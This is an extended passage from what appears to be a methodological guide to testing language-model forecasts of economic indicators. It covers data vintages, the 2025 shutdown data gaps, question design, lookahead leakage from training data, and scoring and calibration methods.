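Scoring against a chosen vintage requires a record of old values, because agencies' main databases usually show only the current ones. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context*, researchers can get archives of each payroll release from the Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis. The St. Louis archive, ALFRED, lets users retrieve many US series as they stood on a past date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also offers files of every payroll value it has published since its first estimates for May 2003.

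Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built the Philadelphia Fed's real-time data set, whose earliest vintage dates from November 1965. In a 2003 paper, they repeated several well-known economic studies on different vintages and found that some of the results did not hold up. Forecast scores can also depend on the vintage, so they are worth recalculating with a second one.

Testers also need archived data to write the prompt. In a retrospective test set in mid-July 2025, the prompt should give May's payroll growth as 144,000, the figure published at the time. Supplying the current figure of 13,000 would reveal a slowdown that forecasters could not yet see in the data. Omitting the number and relying on the model's memory would not solve the problem, because a model may mix first releases with revised values, as Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found for GDP in *Total Recall?*.

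### The missing month of October 2025

From October 1 to November 12, 2025, a lapse in funding closed US federal agencies or left them with reduced staff. The effects differed between indicators that people usually mention together. *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* lists the changes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' schedule. The Bureau published the September jobs report on November 20, almost seven weeks late. It cancelled the October report but published October's payroll figures with November's on December 16.

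There will never be an official unemployment rate for October 2025. The household survey did not take place that month, and the Bureau decided not to collect the answers retroactively, as it explains in *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. It produced no estimates for the fourth quarter and averaged eleven months for its 2025 annual figures. The jobs report of November 2026 still has a dash in place of the October rate. There is also no overall CPI for October. The Bureau could not collect that month's survey prices and issued no release, according to *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. It published a few indexes that draw on other sources, but without the overall index for October, there is no official one-month change in it for October or November.

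A question about "the October jobs report" had no answer. A question about October payroll growth could be answered, but the figure came more than five weeks late. A question about the quarter's highest unemployment rate is harder to settle, because the Bureau has rates only for November and December.

Estimates used to fill such gaps are not observations, and they depend on the method. The Bureau used two methods for the missing October consumer prices. To calculate the November index, it carried September's survey prices forward to October. For seasonal adjustment, it used the geometric mean of the September and November indexes. If an index was 100.0 in September and 100.4 in November, the first method implies no change in October and the second implies a rise of about 0.2%.

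The gap also affected later figures. The Bureau normally compares rents in one part of its sample with those six months earlier, and takes the sixth root of the ratio to get a monthly change. It had no October rents, so it carried forward those from April 2025. In April 2026 it therefore had to take the sixth root of a twelve-month change. If rents were rising by 3% a year, this method would give a monthly increase of about 0.5% (1.03^(1/6) − 1) instead of the usual 0.25%. The 0.6% rise in consumer prices that the Bureau reported for April 2026 includes this effect, so an explanation that omits it attributes to the economy a part of the rise that came from the missing data.

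### Writing a question that has one answer

Before the shutdown, a careful tester could have written the following question about October payrolls:

> By how many thousands did seasonally adjusted US nonfarm payroll employment (series CES0000000001) change from September to October 2025, according to the first Bureau of Labor Statistics news release to give this change? If no such release appears by January 31, 2026, the question is void.

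The series code rules out the household survey's measure of employment and the version without seasonal adjustment. "By how many thousands" sets the units. The phrase "change from September to October" specifies the transformation, which is the calculation that turns the published series into the outcome. If the question didn't specify the transformation, someone might use the employment level or the change from a year earlier.

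The question uses the change reported in a single release because combining levels from different releases can give a very different number. On June 6, 2025, the Bureau also cut job growth for March from 185,000 to 120,000 and for April from 177,000 to 147,000. Together, the cuts lowered the April employment level by 95,000. Subtracting the old April level from the new May level would have given growth of 44,000 instead of 139,000. By that mistaken calculation, the forecast of 60,000 would have been too high even on the day of the first release.

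The deadline leaves room for a delay, and the last sentence covers the case where the figure never appears. A tester could instead name a substitute source, but would have to do so before collecting forecasts. The same rule should apply to every forecaster, and the scoring program must follow it too. According to *BLS handling of missing data*, the Bureau's database marks a missing value with a dash. A program that reads the dash as zero would score forecasts against an unemployment rate of 0%.

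Forecasts need a deadline that doesn't depend on the release date. If they stay open until the release, a seven-week delay gives the model seven more weeks of news, and its score is no longer comparable with those for months with on-time releases.

### Outcomes outside economics

Counts of deaths in armed conflicts have similar problems. Researchers compile them from news reports and other accounts, some of which appear months after the fighting. A question about deaths in a given month should therefore name the data set and the edition. Epidemic data change as hospitals and laboratories send in late reports, so counts for the most recent weeks are often too low at first. Health agencies may also change the definition of a case. For both deaths and infections, published counts are estimates of the true numbers, and revisions can improve them.

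The certified count in an election determines who takes office. Totals change after election night, but a question that names the certifying authority has a lasting answer, apart from rare recounts and court rulings. A share's closing price on a named exchange is also final in nearly all cases. Databases rescale old prices after a company splits its shares, so the question should specify the price that the exchange recorded on the day.

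## Keeping the answer out of the forecast

Even a carefully chosen outcome cannot test a forecast if the model already had access to it. This leakage makes the model look more accurate than it will be on the next data release.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give a simple formula for the effect. Split the outcome into a part that a forecaster could have predicted at the time and a part *ε* that nobody could. If a forecast gets the predictable part right and leakage supplies a share *k* of the rest, the forecast misses by (1 − *k*)*ε*, and its expected squared error is

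(1 − *k*)² Var(*ε*)

If *ε* has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the best possible forecast without leakage has a mean squared error of 0.25. Leakage of 40% of *ε* reduces this to 0.6² × 0.25 = 0.09. A tester who sees only the score cannot tell whether the forecaster was skilful or had partial access to the answer.

### How outcomes reach a model

The answer can get into a forecast most directly through the model's training text. That text may include the April inflation figure, for example, and the model may reproduce it when someone asks for a forecast.

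Text written after the forecast date can influence a forecast even when the model can't reproduce the actual figure. A model trained on articles from 2023 has learned from many accounts of how shortages in 2021 contributed to high inflation. When asked to forecast as if it were January 2021, it may give shortages more weight than forecasters did at the time. Crane and colleagues describe a similar case in which Sarkar and Vafa (2024) asked GPT-4 to find risks in companies' earnings calls from before the pandemic, and its answers sometimes mentioned pandemics and Covid.

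Web search can also reveal the outcome to the model, even if the tester limits the search to pages published before the forecast date. A news site may update an article after that date but leave the original publication date on it. A search engine may also rank an old article highly because later events made it important. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, warn that a careless search set-up can bias a test, and cite an example with Google's search engine from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and others, 2025).

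Hindsight can also bias the choice of questions. Someone who writes questions in 2026 about bank failures in 2023 will most easily remember the banks that failed. If most of the questions are about those banks, a model that usually answers "yes" will score well without any information about banking. Every month has a release, so monthly indicators largely avoid this problem as long as the tester doesn't pick only the dramatic months.

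Finally, a tester may misjudge the knowledge cutoff. Eliseev and Seleznev avoid the term because a model's information often doesn't end at its stated cutoff. They count only periods after the model's release as safe. Crane and colleagues note that newer text can enter the training data by accident, and that people who help with the final stages of training know about later events. They also found that a model's information thins out before the cutoff. For most of the indicators they examined, the model's errors roughly doubled over the year before it, perhaps because few books and academic papers about those months existed yet.

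### What a model remembers about the economy

Crane and colleagues measured memory directly by asking Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model from Anthropic, for the values of four US indicators in each quarter since the 1940s. The model had no web access but could use everything it had learned. The researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table gives the root-mean-square error against the fully revised data, in percentage points.

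| Indicator | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Consumer price inflation over four quarters | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| GDP growth, annualized | 3.54 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Industrial production growth, annualized | 7.59 | 3.74 | 2.60 |

In a retrospective test on unemployment in the 2010s, the model would therefore be forecasting numbers it can recall almost exactly. For GDP, the model's answers followed recessions and recoveries but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. Part of the improvement over time may be because the indicators were more volatile in the earlier decades.

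The model's memory also mixed first-release and revised data. When the researchers asked for fully revised GDP growth, a weighted average of the revised figure (59%) and the first release (41%) best described the answers. When they asked for the first release, the revised figure still had a weight of 34%. A model with this kind of memory can't faithfully simulate a past forecaster, because what it recalls about the most recent quarter includes revisions that nobody had seen at the time.

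Crane and colleagues then tested whether growth in the next quarter affected the model's memory of growth in the current one, even when they told it to ignore later data. They compared the model's errors with the amount by which next-quarter growth differed from professional forecasts. A simple comparison showed no relationship, but one appeared after they controlled for current and past growth and the professional forecast. In data from 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020, each extra percentage point of unexpected growth in the next quarter was associated with an estimate for the current quarter about 0.16 points higher. They call this evidence preliminary, and it depends on the professional forecasts having used nearly all the information available at the time.

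Forecasters also need to know which figures are already out. For each day in a 60-week period from January 2014, the researchers asked the model to name the latest available release of each of 13 monthly series. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one series named a release that had not yet appeared. Each series had this problem on fewer than 7% of days, but the errors fell on different days. Some were understandable, such as placing the December 2014 jobs report on its usual date when it came out a week later, on January 9, 2015. Telling the model to be less cautious reduced outdated answers about consumer prices but produced more premature ones.

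In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found stronger recall than Crane and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues report that the model in the 2025 study often reproduced economic and financial values from before its training cutoff almost word for word, even when identifying details were hidden or it was told to ignore information after a given historical date. Crane and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the choice of model or the wording of the request. A tester therefore can't assume that one study's recall rates apply to another model.

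### GPT-4 Turbo before and after its cutoff

Alam and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo both live and retrospectively. They collected live forecasts every hour from May 13, 2024 to June 30, 2025. In October 2025, they sent the model almost the same request with dates from January 2019 to April 2024, again without web access, and told it each time to use only information available on that date.

The researchers averaged the forecasts of each month's inflation made during that month and compared the averages with the inflation data as they stood in August 2025. Their benchmark was the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily nowcast, which combines recent price trends with current oil and petrol prices (Stevanović, 2026, *Who Saw It Coming?*).

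| Test | GPT-4 Turbo, mean squared error | Cleveland Fed, mean squared error | Ratio | GPT-4 Turbo, wrong direction | Cleveland Fed, wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective, January 2019 to April 2023 | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| Retrospective, May 2023 to April 2024 | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| Live, May 2024 to June 2025 | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

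A ratio above 1 means that GPT-4 Turbo did worse than the Cleveland Fed. A note under the paper's table states this the wrong way round. The last two columns show how often each forecast moved in the opposite direction from inflation. In the live test, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 7 of 13 monthly changes, about as often as a coin toss would be.

The split between the first two rows assumes a cutoff of April 2023. If the true cutoff was December 2023, the other date OpenAI has given, eight of the twelve months in the second row belong in the first.

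GPT-4 Turbo's error was smallest in the live test, at about 0.28 points compared with 0.47 before the cutoff (the square roots of 0.080 and 0.217). Inflation was much steadier by then, which made it easier for every forecaster to predict, so Alam and colleagues prefer the ratio of GPT-4 Turbo's error to the Cleveland Fed's. That ratio rose because the Cleveland Fed's mean squared error fell by a factor of about nine between the first and last rows, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell by a factor of less than three.

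The pattern of forecasts for later months also changed after the cutoff. For dates before the cutoff, the model predicted a rise when inflation was unusually low and a fall when it was high. In the live test, its forecasts for the following year started from about the same level every month and followed nearly parallel paths, regardless of how inflation had changed.

Leakage is only one possible reason for the difference. After its cutoff, a model without web access lacks the outcome, but it also lacks last month's inflation, recent petrol prices and other facts that any forecaster would have had. Eliseev and Seleznev call the resulting distortion context bias. The missing outcome or the missing context could explain the rise in the ratio from 2.2 to 12.8. Alam and colleagues supplied the top ten Bing search results and report that the forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become more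 accurate. They do not publish the results of this test, so it is unclear how much the forecasts would have improved with better information.

The clearest sign of leakage is that 17.5% of the forecasts dated May 2021 for inflation in May 2022 were exactly 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. The actual rate for May 2022 was 8.53%. Alam and colleagues call this potential leakage, and it is hard to see what in the data up to May 2021 would have led to such a precise and unusual forecast.

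These results make earlier successes less convincing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024), Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici found that retrospective inflation forecasts from PaLM, a Google model, were generally more accurate than those of professional forecasters. When Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for retrospective forecasts, it also followed inflation closely through the large swings of 2020 to 2022, but its accuracy did not carry over to later months. GPT-4 Turbo's results show that a model can do well on retrospective forecasts before its cutoff and poorly afterwards. The live results don't prove that PaLM's forecasts were contaminated, because the two studies used different models and benchmarks.

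### Moving the same data to 2030

Eliseev and Seleznev, of the Bank of Russia, developed a test for dates well before a model's cutoff. They write a request dated May 15, 2005, which gives the latest US interest rate (3.0%), GDP growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%) and asks for the interest rate a year later. In it, they instruct the model to ignore everything it learned about the world after May 15, 2002, apart from these figures. They then write a second version that keeps this instruction and the same figures but is dated February 15, 2030, presents the figures as current, and asks for the rate in February 2031.

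A model that follows the instruction has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should not depend on the date. The researchers run each version 100 times and measure the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of forecasts. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they shuffle the 200 forecasts between the two groups 10,000 times and count how often a gap at least as large appears.

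They did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 with three openly available models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three failed for interest rates, inflation and GDP growth, even after a strict correction for the number of dates. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, all three models made lower forecasts with the real date than with the date changed to 2030.

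DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for the 2008 forecasts often seemed to follow the rules. They cited low interest rates and slow growth as reasons why a recession was more likely than high inflation, usually without mentioning later events. But when the same figures were dated 2030, the model gave more weight to inflation risk. A tester who read only the 2008 explanation would probably not have suspected that the date mattered.

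A model can fail this test even if the outcome did not leak. Kimi-K2 often referred to interest-rate cuts and financial stress between 2005 and 2008. This broke the instruction, but a real forecaster in November 2008 would have known about both. The researchers also ran a version that let the models use everything up to the forecast date. All three failed again, but this version can't separate leakage from context bias. A manual check of the answers found some clear leaks. For example, Qwen3's explanation for a forecast dated August 2008 mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

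A model might also respond to the year itself, perhaps because it associates 2030 with different economic conditions. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev told the models to ignore everything after August 2025, close to their release, and varied the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts changed somewhat, but usually much less than they had between the real dates and 2030. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, so its results are less certain, although large differences remained when the researchers compared matching months. Similar forecasts for the real dates and 2030 would not rule out leakage either, because leaked information could push both sets of forecasts in the same direction.

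### Asking for the outcome without the evidence

Gao and colleagues measured how well a model recalled each outcome, then checked whether its forecasts were more accurate for outcomes it recalled better. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available Meta model with a stated cutoff of December 2023. They gave it only a company's name, stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown".

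A language model computes a probability for each word that could come next, and the researchers can read these probabilities without waiting for an answer. Their recall measure *R* is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down". If the model gives 60% to "up", 10% to "down" and 30% to "unknown", *R* is 0.7.

On July 28, 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares at one point traded about 318% higher. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 from the company's name, stock symbol and the date alone. From 2012 to 2023, *R* was at least 0.95 for about 23% of the company-days in the sample. In 2024, after the cutoff, *R* was below 0.0001 for all 7,806 queries.

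The model then read news headlines and rated each as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. With *F* for this rating, the researchers fitted

next-day return = *β*₁*F* + *β*₂*R* + *β*₃(*F* × *R*) + error

If memory plays no part in the ratings, they should predict returns equally well whether *R* is high or low, and *β*₃ should be zero. A positive *β*₃ means the ratings predict returns better on days the model remembers. In 91,357 headlines from before the cutoff, a one-step better rating went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in *R* added 0.067 percentage points to this effect, or about a third. In a similar test on companies' investment spending, the same increase added about 12%.

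The test can detect leakage, but it does not measure how much of the accuracy is due to it. Its users also have to rule out other reasons why forecasts might work better on memorable days. Average recall for share prices peaked in 2020, when prices moved unusually sharply, and headlines may have been followed by larger moves that year whether or not the model remembered them. Gao and colleagues report that the effect of *R* disappeared in 2024, as it should if memory caused it. But *R* was practically zero for every company that year, so there was almost no variation from which to estimate an effect.

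### Four tests on exchange rates

Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, gave GPT-4o 174,820 economic data releases for ten currencies, without their dates. Each release included the indicator's name, the released value, the previous value and the consensus forecast. GPT-4o judged whether the release would strengthen or weaken the currency. Each month, a hypothetical investor bought the two currencies with the best balance of judgements and sold the two with the worst. From 1996 to 2024, this strategy had a Sharpe ratio above 0.7, meaning that its average return in excess of a risk-free investment was more than 0.7 times the standard deviation of that excess return.

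To see whether memory explained the profits, Izadyar asked GPT-4o to guess the year of each release from the same undated information. On average across years, 5.7% of the guesses that named a given year were right, compared with about 3.4% for random guesses among 29 years. This is good evidence that the model could rarely use a memory of what a currency did in a particular month, because it couldn't identify the month.

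Another test compared GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) with GPT-3.5 (cutoff September 2021). If memory mattered, GPT-3.5 should have done worse than GPT-4o between those dates. The two models' judgements remained highly correlated, and the difference between their average scores did not change significantly. However, the regression behind the second result compares the scores the models gave to currencies, not how well those scores predicted returns, so one model could become less accurate without its average score changing. Izadyar also notes that two years may be too short to detect a small difference.

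Izadyar then asked GPT-4o 1,000 times for the correlation between a country's inflation or unemployment and the next month's return on its currency. For the British pound, the answers varied widely and their average was not close to the true value. The results were similar for other currencies. The model couldn't state the correlation, but it may still have learned from later commentary which kinds of news tended to move currencies, and applied that pattern.

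In the last test, Izadyar had GPT-4o recall whether each currency rose or fell in each month. A portfolio based only on these answers had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91. It performed best during the 2008 financial crisis and gained almost nothing after the cutoff. The original strategy's returns were negatively related to this portfolio's and remained significant after controlling for them. Izadyar takes all four tests as evidence against leakage. The last one also shows that GPT-4o had memorized a good deal about past currency movements, so the study would have been much harder to trust if the releases had been dated.

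### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore anything it knows from after the forecast date, but the evidence that this works is poor. GPT-4 Turbo produced its 8.6% despite such an instruction, and the three models in the fake-date tests had a warning in capital letters. Crane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5's forecasts for 1995 to 2019 were only modestly less accurate when it was told to ignore later information than when it could use everything it remembered.

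Researchers sometimes check such instructions by asking about a famous event. The simulated finance chiefs passed one such check by staying optimistic in early 2020. Alam and colleagues argue that a model may exclude a pandemic or an election, which its training text covers heavily, more easily than an ordinary inflation figure. Passing a check on a famous event is therefore weak evidence that the instructions work for routine data.

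Masking removes names, dates or other details that could identify the case. It worked fairly well for Izadyar's undated releases, but it also removes information that a forecaster would legitimately use. A 2% inflation rate can mean something different in Japan in 1998 than in Britain in 2015. Masking also fails when the remaining details identify the period, as a one-month jump of about ten percentage points in US unemployment identifies April 2020.

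A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv, Manela and Wu, 2025) presents a series of such models, each with its own end date. If the training text is dated correctly, a model can't remember outcomes from after its end date. But training is expensive, and Eliseev and Seleznev point out that the date-limited models they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern commercial ones. A newer one described by Gao and colleagues has 4 billion parameters, compared with about 70 billion for Llama-3.3-70B. A date-limited model can show what was predictable from text at the time, but not how well a larger model would have forecast.

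A tester can evaluate the larger model only on outcomes from after its cutoff, which leaves few observations. If monthly errors were independent and normally distributed, a mean squared error over *T* months would have a standard error of about √(2/*T*) times its value, or 41% for one year and 18% for five. Errors in neighbouring months tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The tester also has to know the cutoff and be sure that the provider has not updated the model since. If the model has no access to recent data, the test will also understate how well it could forecast with them.

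Live tests avoid the uncertainty about cutoffs, because no training text or web page can contain a figure that does not exist yet, but they take longer. Alam and colleagues set up their test in April 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo, the newest version then available. When they published the results in January 2026, they had only 14 months of outcomes, and newer models had replaced GPT-4 Turbo. Live tests can still have other design mistakes. Their request included "Jan2024: 3.2%" as a format example, and they can't rule out that the model treated it as information about inflation.

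### Reconstructing the forecasts of 2021

A live test can't be repeated for an event that is already over. Stevanović asks why forecasters missed the US inflation surge of 2021. Monthly inflation that year averaged 6.93% annualized, while forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US panel, averaged 3.89%. In one part of the study, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o forecast 2021 inflation as an economist who had worked through the 1970s, as one who started in the mid-2000s, or with no assigned role. They received economic data as published in January, April, July or October 2021. Each model made five sets of forecasts for each combination of role and data date, for a total of 120.

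Both models had trained on text from after 2021, so the forecasts alone can't show what anyone could have predicted at the time. Stevanović looks at the difference between the two roles instead. Let *μ* be the forecast that a role would produce without leakage and *λ* the amount that leakage adds. If *λ* is the same for both roles, it cancels:

(*μ*_experienced + *λ*) − (*μ*_young + *λ*) = *μ*_experienced − *μ*_young

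With the January data, the model forecast 3.87% in the experienced role and 2.42% in the young role, a gap of 1.45 percentage points. The gap was 1.70 points in April and 0.38 in October.

The assumption of equal leakage is doubtful. The description of the experienced economist mentions the 1970s oil embargo and the high inflation that followed, as do many later articles about 2021. Stevanović acknowledges that these words could make the model draw more on later text when it forecasts in the experienced role, but points out that the forecasts without a role always fell between the other two and that the gap narrowed over the year, which would be hard to explain if the gap came from leakage.

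The gap narrows partly because each forecast is an average for the whole of 2021, including months for which the model already had data. By October, only three months were left to forecast. The roles differed by 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 points for those months, an average of about 1.5, which is as large as the gap in January. Averaged over all twelve months, the difference is 0.38 points.

Leakage is also unlikely to affect both forecasts equally if later knowledge pulls each one part of the way towards the true figure, as in the formula from Gao and colleagues. Suppose the two roles would have forecast 3.5% and 2.0% without leakage, and leakage moves both 20% of the way to the true figure of 6.93%. It adds about 0.7 points to the first forecast and 1.0 to the second, so the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 1.2 points. The comparison still shows which role produces the higher inflation forecast, but it understates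 the difference.

No retrospective test can validate the forecasts themselves, because neither model existed in January 2021. Researchers could check the gap by giving the same roles to a model trained only on text up to the end of 2020. Stevanović compares the gap with a February 2021 survey of US households, in which people over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% and people under 40 expected 3.0%. The similarity is encouraging, but the models may have read about such age differences. Repeating the experiment for periods in which the 1970s were a poor guide would also help, since Stevanović chose 2021 knowing that they had been a good guide.

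## Scoring forecasts and measuring calibration

In the running example, the model forecast April inflation of 2.9% and the agency published 3.1%. Whether a miss of 0.2 percentage points is bad depends on how well other forecasters did and on the forecast's stated uncertainty. Judging that uncertainty requires more than a single number from the model.

### Getting a distribution from a model

The simplest way to get a probabilistic forecast from a model is to ask for one. The analyst's model gave an 80% range of 2.6% to 3.2% for inflation. The ends of this range are quantiles, values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. If the remaining 20% is split equally above and below the range, inflation has a 10% chance of falling below 2.6% and a 90% chance of falling below 3.2%. If the forecast also follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, its standard deviation is about 0.23 percentage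 points.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate statistics such as the average salary for a certain kind of job, and tried two ways of eliciting a distribution. The model either chose a type of curve and stated its parameters, or gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The choice made little difference to the results for the two models on which the researchers compared these methods. But models can make mistakes when stating parameters. For example, the lognormal, a common curve, takes the logarithm of the median as a parameter, so a model that enters 30 for an hourly wage of $30 has stated a median of about $10 trillion.

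Quantiles give only some points of a forecast distribution, but the tester can fit a curve to fill in the rest. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes this for forecasts of GDP growth, where four quantiles are just enough to determine a skewed curve with four parameters.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and collect the answers. This is slow, but usually necessary if the tester wants the model's own probabilities for a number. A number typically takes several tokens, the small pieces of text in which a model writes. The model computes probabilities only for the next token, so it never produces a list of probabilities for all possible inflation rates. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) found a shortcut for an openly available Meta model by training a small program to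 predict the spread of the model's answers from its internal state before it wrote any digits. The training target was 100 sampled answers per question, so the program learned to predict the model's answers rather than actual outcomes.

If the answer fits into one token, a tester can read the model's probability for each possible answer directly. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used questions whose answers are powers of ten. The correct answer for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, for example, is 13, meaning 10¹³. They built ranges for GPT-4o mini from its most probable answers. At a target of 90%, these ranges contained the correct answer 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the ranges the model stated when asked.

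### The spread of repeated answers

Suppose the analyst asks the model for an inflation forecast a hundred times and nearly every answer lies between 2.8% and 3.0%. This range shows only how much the answers vary, not the model's 95% range for inflation.

The tester can change that variation by adjusting the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, but this doesn't change how uncertain April's inflation is. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) points out that repeated answers become nearly identical when the model always picks the most probable token, and that a very high temperature adds noise.

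Even at an ordinary setting, repeated answers share the model's errors. When GPT-4o played a set of characters for Iadisernia and Camassa, the characters' forecasts for current-year inflation had a standard deviation of 0.030 points in a typical round, compared with 0.164 among the human forecasters. At least half of the characters gave the same number. A 90% range based on that standard deviation would extend only 0.05 points on either side of the median.

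Disagreement between models can be uninformative too. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) measured how much seven models differed when they rated companies' conference calls on thirteen measures. Calls on which the models disagreed more were not followed by larger errors in analysts' forecasts or by more disagreement among analysts.

### How often stated ranges contain the answer

Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. For *N* ranges with lower ends *l*ᵢ and upper ends *u*ᵢ,

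Coverage = (number of cases with *l*ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ ≤ *u*ᵢ) / *N*

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured coverage on 1,000 numerical questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search a fixed collection of older news articles. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models for population statistics, such as the share of people with high blood pressure in a given country.

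| Study | Kind of question | Stated level | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Events and quantities in the news | 90% | At most 79.1% for any of 11 models |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on model and settings |
| Epstein and colleagues | Powers of ten | 99% | About 65% on average |

All three studies found that the ranges were too narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage in the table, 79.1% against a target of 90%. With 1,000 questions, chance would rarely move coverage by more than two or three points, so it can't explain the gap. The true gap may be larger, because some of the questions did not really require a forecast. One published example is how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide by 2035, a figure that governments settled in November 2024.

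Coverage also depends on how the range is requested. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75.3% when Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a 90% range and 68.2% when they asked for a range without naming a level. But models may not adjust their ranges enough when the requested level changes. GPT-4o mini's coverage was 63%, 59% and 64% when Epstein and colleagues asked for 90%, 95% and 99% ranges. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as though it uses only part of its own distribution each time and misses the extremes. This would explain why coverage barely changed, but it remains a hypothesis.

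None of these studies followed one economic indicator through many releases, so their figures justify checking an inflation range but can't be used to correct it. In *Methodological Insights into Structural Causal Modelling and Uncertainty-Aware Forecasting for Economic Indicators*, Cerutti (2025) forecast US unemployment with Chronos, a system that applies language-model methods to sequences of numbers, and proposed treating an outcome outside its 90% range as a possible sign of a shock or a structural change in the economy. Checking the range matters for this use because, if the true coverage were 75%, 25% of ordinary quarters would be flagged.

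### Comparing point forecasts with a benchmark

A forecast error is easier to interpret when compared with another forecast's error on the same release. The usual comparison divides the model's mean squared error by that of a benchmark forecast. For April alone, the squared errors are 0.04 for the model, 0.36 for a forecast that repeats March's 2.5%, and 0.01 for the consensus of 3.0%. The model's ratio is 0.11 against the no-change forecast and 4 against the consensus.

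Ratios also help when a test covers several indicators, because errors in thousands of jobs can't be averaged with errors in percentage points. Dividing each error by the typical size of past surprises for that indicator also solves this problem. Zhao and colleagues object that a few events still dominate an equally weighted sum of errors, and that a release that barely interests investors gets the same weight as one that moves markets. They prefer scores based on market prices, which the next section covers.

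A ratio doesn't show whether the difference could be due to chance. In 1995, the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test for this. For each release *t*, subtract the benchmark's squared error from the model's to get *d*ₜ, and let *d̄* be the average over *T* releases. The test statistic is

DM = *d̄* / √(*V*/*T*)

*V* is the variance of the differences when they are unrelated over time. When neighbouring differences are correlated, *V* also includes twice their covariances. In a large sample, a test statistic beyond about ±2 would be unusual if the two forecasters were equally accurate in the long run.

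In the live test by Alam and colleagues, the mean squared errors over 14 months were 0.080 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.011 for the Cleveland Fed, so *d̄* is 0.069. They did not report a DM test or how much the monthly differences varied. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.1 and were unrelated from month to month, DM would be 0.069 / (0.1/√14) ≈ 2.6, which is fairly strong evidence of a real gap. With a standard deviation of 0.2, DM would be 1.3, and a few bad months could account for the whole gap. DM can be small because the sample is too short to reveal a difference, so a small value does not show that two forecasters are equally good.

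### Testing for bias and overreaction

A forecaster can lose to a benchmark in ways that call for different remedies. The regression that Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz introduced in 1969 helps to separate them. It relates the outcome to the forecast:

*y*ₜ = *a* + *bŷ*ₜ + *u*ₜ

If the forecasts are right on average at every level, the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1. The tester checks both together, because an error in one can partly offset an error in the other.

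An intercept of 0.2 with a slope of 1 means that forecasts are on average 0.2 points too low, whatever their level. A slope below 1 means that they move too far. If inflation averages 2.5% in months when the model forecasts 2% and 3.5% in months when it forecasts 4%, the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 1.5. When both forecasts are equally common, the average error is zero, so checking only the average would not reveal the problem. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts move in the right direction but not far enough, and a slope of zero means that they contain no usable information about how outcomes vary.

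Putting the outcome on the left of the equation matters because good forecasts vary less than outcomes do. They leave out whatever nobody could have predicted, so if the forecast and outcome were swapped, even an ideal forecaster would have a slope below 1.

Passing the test shows only modest skill, because inflation changes slowly and a forecast that repeats last month's rate will often come close to an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The test also needs forecasts that vary, since a slope estimated from nearly constant forecasts is very imprecise. GPT-4 Turbo's live forecasts for later months stayed near the same level whatever inflation did.

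### Splitting the Brier score

A tester can draw a calibration curve by grouping probability forecasts, as Brier did for rain, and plotting the observed frequency in each group against the stated probability. Points on the diagonal show good calibration. A point below it means the events happened less often than stated. With 20 forecasts in the 70% group, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 10 points, so a frequency of 60% or 80% is consistent with good calibration.

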